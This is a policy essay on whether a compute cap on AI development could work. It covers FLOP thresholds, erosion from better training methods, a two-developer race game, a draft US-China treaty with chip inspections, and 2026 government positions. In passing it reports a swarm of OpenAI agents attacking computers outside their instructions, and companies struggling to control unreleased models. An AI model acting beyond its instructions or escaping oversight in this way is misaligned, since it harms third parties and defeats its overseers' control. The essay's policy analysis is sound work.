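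Measuring a model's compute requires rules about what to count. Under the rules in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, a fine-tuned model's total includes the compute of the model it started from. A distilled model, which learns from the output of a larger one, has the larger model's compute included as well. Without that rule, a company could train a large model, teach a small one to copy it, and declare only the small one. The rules exclude failed attempts that are discarded. This seems reasonable for abandoned projects, but it lets a company use far more than 10²⁷ FLOP to find out which attempt works.

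When Aguirre chose the training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, it was 10 to 100 times the compute used to train the leading models. Keep the Future Human's *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made* puts those models at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025. Developers may have reached the limit since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model over 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts the growth of the largest training runs at 4.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP by about August 2026.

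The running limit looks too high to deal with the problem of many copies. Karnofsky assumed that a human-level AI would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, in which case a single system under Aguirre's limit could run a million copies at human speed. If each copy needed 10¹⁷, the upper estimate for a brain that Trazzi and Yampolskiy use, the system could still run a thousand. Aguirre chose the limit to rule out superintelligence and would let governments adjust it, but to get down to ten copies they would have to cut it by a factor of 100,000 on Karnofsky's figure, or 100 on the higher one.

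FLOP per second is also a crude measure of how much work a machine does. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new index, from November 2026, that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li found that the index grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported nearly 1.8 times as much work as before. A limit set in FLOP per second would not have restricted this gain.

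Better methods also weaken the training limit over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the limit was set.

| Years after the limit takes effect | What 10²⁷ FLOP is worth in first-year compute | Limit that would hold ability constant |
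|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |

The threefold annual figure is only an illustration. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, the factor after three years would be about 16 instead of 27. He admits that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same trend.

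A government could keep lowering the limit. In the example, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, which is within the range of models that companies were already selling in early 2025. Raising the limit, however, would reduce the regulator's workload. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, and concluded that regulators using a fixed threshold must either handle the growing number of models or raise the threshold. This growth is mostly a problem for reporting and licensing, which Aguirre's plan also includes, since an effective outright ban would leave no models above the limit to inspect.

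Most published figures on AI prices concern the cost of running AI rather than training it, which limits their use as a measure of how quickly this erosion happens. The thirteenfold yearly fall that Epoch found is in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with a finished model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports, for example, that the cost of answering questions from a hard science exam at 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Costs fall fastest just after a level of performance first appears, by a factor of 75 a year, and the rate slows to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later.

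Those figures can't go straight into the table above, because prices depend on competition and chips as well as on better methods. A developer can also make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which uses more training compute. The running prices are also in dispute. Zhu's quality-adjusted index falls by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But Zhu finds that the price per completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length use more tokens, which cancelled the saving on each token. Lower running prices make it easier to afford many copies of a model, but they are poor evidence of how fast a training limit goes out of date.

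### Rough lines and the burden of proof

Defenders of a cap can reply that legislators will never have a perfect definition of human-level intelligence, but that laws often use rough lines. A drink-driving limit catches some people who would have got home safely and misses others who shouldn't be on the road, yet few people want to abolish it. The EU's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to pick out models that may pose "systemic risks".

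The comparison with drink-driving limits is a good answer to the complaint that any line will be somewhat arbitrary, but a weaker answer to the concern that a compute limit will become outdated. Alcohol affects drivers much as it did fifty years ago, so a limit that was sensible then is still roughly sensible, whereas a compute limit set three years ago may now allow much more capable systems. A compute cap would need a schedule for lowering it, or a regulator with the power to do so quickly, and companies that had planned around the old limit would contest each reduction.

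Aguirre wants definitions of forbidden development to be as crisp as possible, so he relies on compute to rule out superintelligence. He concedes that hard lines are more difficult to draw for AGI, so there he relies on strict liability and licensing, which leave it to developers to prove that their systems are safe.

According to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for a ban, thinks a law need not define superintelligence. It could instead require developers to show that a system won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons, can't overthrow the government and won't escape human control.

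A rule requiring developers to prove their systems are safe would still need a threshold to determine which developers it covers. Mistakes in setting that threshold would be less serious than under the Sanders-Casar bill. The developer of a harmless model just above it would have to file an application and accept some delay, whereas under the bill the developer could face prison. A regulator could therefore set the threshold low without having to determine exactly where human level is. Deciding what counts as proof would be harder. Nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable general system will never escape control, so a strict regulator would in effect ban everything above the threshold, and a lenient one would approve systems on evidence that doesn't establish they are safe.

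## Whether a cap could hold against competition

A developer that can build human-level AI probably knows how to build something better. The same methods would keep working, and the next improvement might need only more chips or a longer training run. A system slightly better than a rival's can win customers, speed up its owner's research or give a government a military advantage. So a developer gains a lot by exceeding the cap if its rivals comply, and falls behind by complying if they don't.

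leplen made the first point in the 2014 forum discussion of Humanville. A reply in the same thread made the second, predicting that people would go on researching stronger AI for economic, military or ideological advantage unless someone found a way to coordinate the whole world.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each reached the cap and must choose whether to stop there or go past it. The numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

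| What they do | Nobody checks | Inspection and a penalty | Nobody checks, but crossing endangers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A goes on, B stops | 5, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, −5 |
| A stops, B goes on | 0, 5 | 0, 2 | −5, 0 |
| Both go on | 2, 2 | −1, −1 | −3, −3 |

When nobody checks, A gains two points by going on, whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B stops, and 2 instead of 0 if B goes on. B is in the same position, so both go on and get 2 each, though they would each have got 3 by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

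Suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a developer that goes past the cap, and the penalty is 6 points. A developer that goes past the cap then loses 3 points on average, more than the 2 it gains, so each developer does better to stop, whatever the other does. If inspectors caught only one offender in four, the average loss would be 1.5 points and both developers would go past the cap again. The penalty must also be enforceable. A country whose new AI had given it a decisive military lead might refuse to accept the penalty, so inspectors would need to catch the violation during training.

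The last column has no inspectors, but if either developer crosses the cap, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each loses 50 points, an average loss of 5. A now prefers to stop if B stops (3 against 0) but still prefers to go on if B goes on (−3 against −5). Neither developer wants a race, but each will join one if it expects the other to. For developers like these, inspection might be enough without any penalty, because each mainly needs to know that the other has stopped.

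Much of the disagreement about whether a cap could hold is about which column describes the people building AI. Elon Musk seems to fit the last column. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) reports that he has indicated he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him.

### What one company's restraint would buy

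The speed of AI research now gives companies a stronger reason to keep developing more capable systems. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors. If that is right, a company that stopped would fall behind faster than it would have a few years ago.

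Its competitors are also close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best models that companies sell access to. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In cybersecurity, the delay is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

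These figures measure how long followers take to match an existing model. Going past it could take longer, because followers can learn from the leaders' publications and from their models' answers, and would lose that help if the leaders stopped. Raschka also compares only public models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Even if the true delays were twice as long, restraint by the leaders alone would delay more capable models by little more than a year. Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think an agreement between the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

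A company can also build a model without selling it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some people inside the companies think training should stop altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A cap on releases would still let the companies run these models internally, where the models could do research on their successors.

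### Restraint so far

Companies sometimes hold back despite competition. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But OpenAI objected to the model's behaviour, not its ability, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

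Company leaders now ask for limits that would also bind their competitors, as one would expect if they feel trapped in the first column or the last. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports a proposal to base limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

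Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for customers and investors' money is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, pointing out that Amodei's company is winning the race. That is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules, though a leader who asks for inspections of his own company is at least offering something competitors can check.

In September 2026 the companies joined President Trump in a weaker accord, which provides for internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary and creates no binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether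 to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, the accord provides for checks similar to the inspections in the second column, but no penalties.

Governments have limited other dangerous technologies, with mixed results. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for inspections, and its members have destroyed every stockpile they declared, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. This contrast suggests that inspection helps. Neither treaty required anyone to give up a product with millions of paying customers, however, so they give much less reason to think that a cap on AI could withstand commercial pressure.

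The public would probably support a slower pace. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. The question did not mention a cap, so the result doesn't show support for one, and people may feel differently about a limit once it delays something they want.

### A draft international agreement

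Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted an agreement that could change the incentives to compete. The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. Members would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

The draft's upper limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so training either would have been illegal under the draft. People could keep using existing models. Although the title mentions only superintelligence, the draft is meant to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so it is a strict cap at or below human level.

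To enforce a cap, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each manages 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a hidden cluster of that size would need only a week to reach 10²² FLOP, above which training runs would require approval, but about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which they would be prohibited.

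Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the checking and allow fewer inspections.

The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They see no alternative because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, so a limit on chips alone would eventually have to cover home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute 7.2-fold, or about two years of ordinary progress. They expect enforcement to be possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research. Governments would interview these researchers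 and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods.

Research into training methods seems the hardest part of a cap to verify. A data centre needs a building and a great deal of electricity, but people can work on a new training method without either until they test it at scale. Interviews might uncover a large secret project, but probably not a few people working at home.

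Members would use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan might still fail. A member might run a covert project, or a new kind of AI might need far less compute. A country that withdrew could start training quickly because the existing chips would survive. Destroying the chips and the factories' supply chain might extend the delay to a decade or more, but would also sacrifice the safe uses of current AI. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders who suspect a covert project elsewhere may consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. This reasoning, which appears in the table's last column, could bring down a treaty even if nobody had cheated.

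The draft may already be somewhat out of date. It relies on controlling training, but Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must also control how people run it. Anthropic's 26% figure suggests that AI is near this point or already past it. A treaty signed now would probably need those more invasive controls from the start.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist. They propose building up in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, as past arms control agreements did. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger. They may be right, but leaders who believed there was a 10 percent risk of extinction might still disagree about whether a rival believed it too.

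### The cost of stopping

ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, called the Sanders-Casar bill a profound mistake. It argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs, and that a ban would give up much of this because of predictions about what AI might become. It favors doing safety research and testing alongside development instead.

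A cap would forgo some of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues list this loss among the drawbacks of their own plan, along with harm to industry and the end of America's lead. The size of the loss depends on how many of the benefits require general AI above the cap, which nobody knows. Their draft would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

ITIF also describes many of the worst risks as speculative. That is fair for extinction but less so for agents acting outside their instructions, because in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei acknowledges that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. This is a forecast, though it runs against his commercial interest.

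ITIF also objects that China will not stop just because America does. Scher and colleagues agree, which is why they want a treaty. The objection is strong against a ban that binds only American companies, but it works against an agreement that binds both countries only if China would refuse to sign or would cheat without getting caught.

China's intentions are unclear. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

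In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build it first. He instead proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit restricts developers less than a cap, so they have less to gain by breaking it. But enforcement still requires monitoring what each company is training, and a foreign competitor can still ignore the rule. If governments can enforce speed limits across borders, the case that a cap is infeasible becomes much weaker, and the main remaining question is whether a cap is desirable.

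Supporters of prohibition answer that delay is also risky. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Scher and colleagues argue that each year of delay will leave inspectors more to find, because chips are spreading and governments may start to build secret facilities. That argument applies even if one is unsure whether a cap is needed, because a government can start counting chips before it decides what to forbid.

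### Where governments stand

No major government has adopted a cap. Some employees of leading AI companies support the Sanders-Casar bill, but Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If Congress has not passed the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

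The British bill also looks unlikely to pass. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's help, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. On 30 November 2026, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could later help enforce a cap, but the compact itself would not limit AI's capabilities.

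World leaders at the United Nations also called for pacing and coordination in September. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their call but wanted practical solutions.

Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The next day, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. The American treasury secretary added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs.
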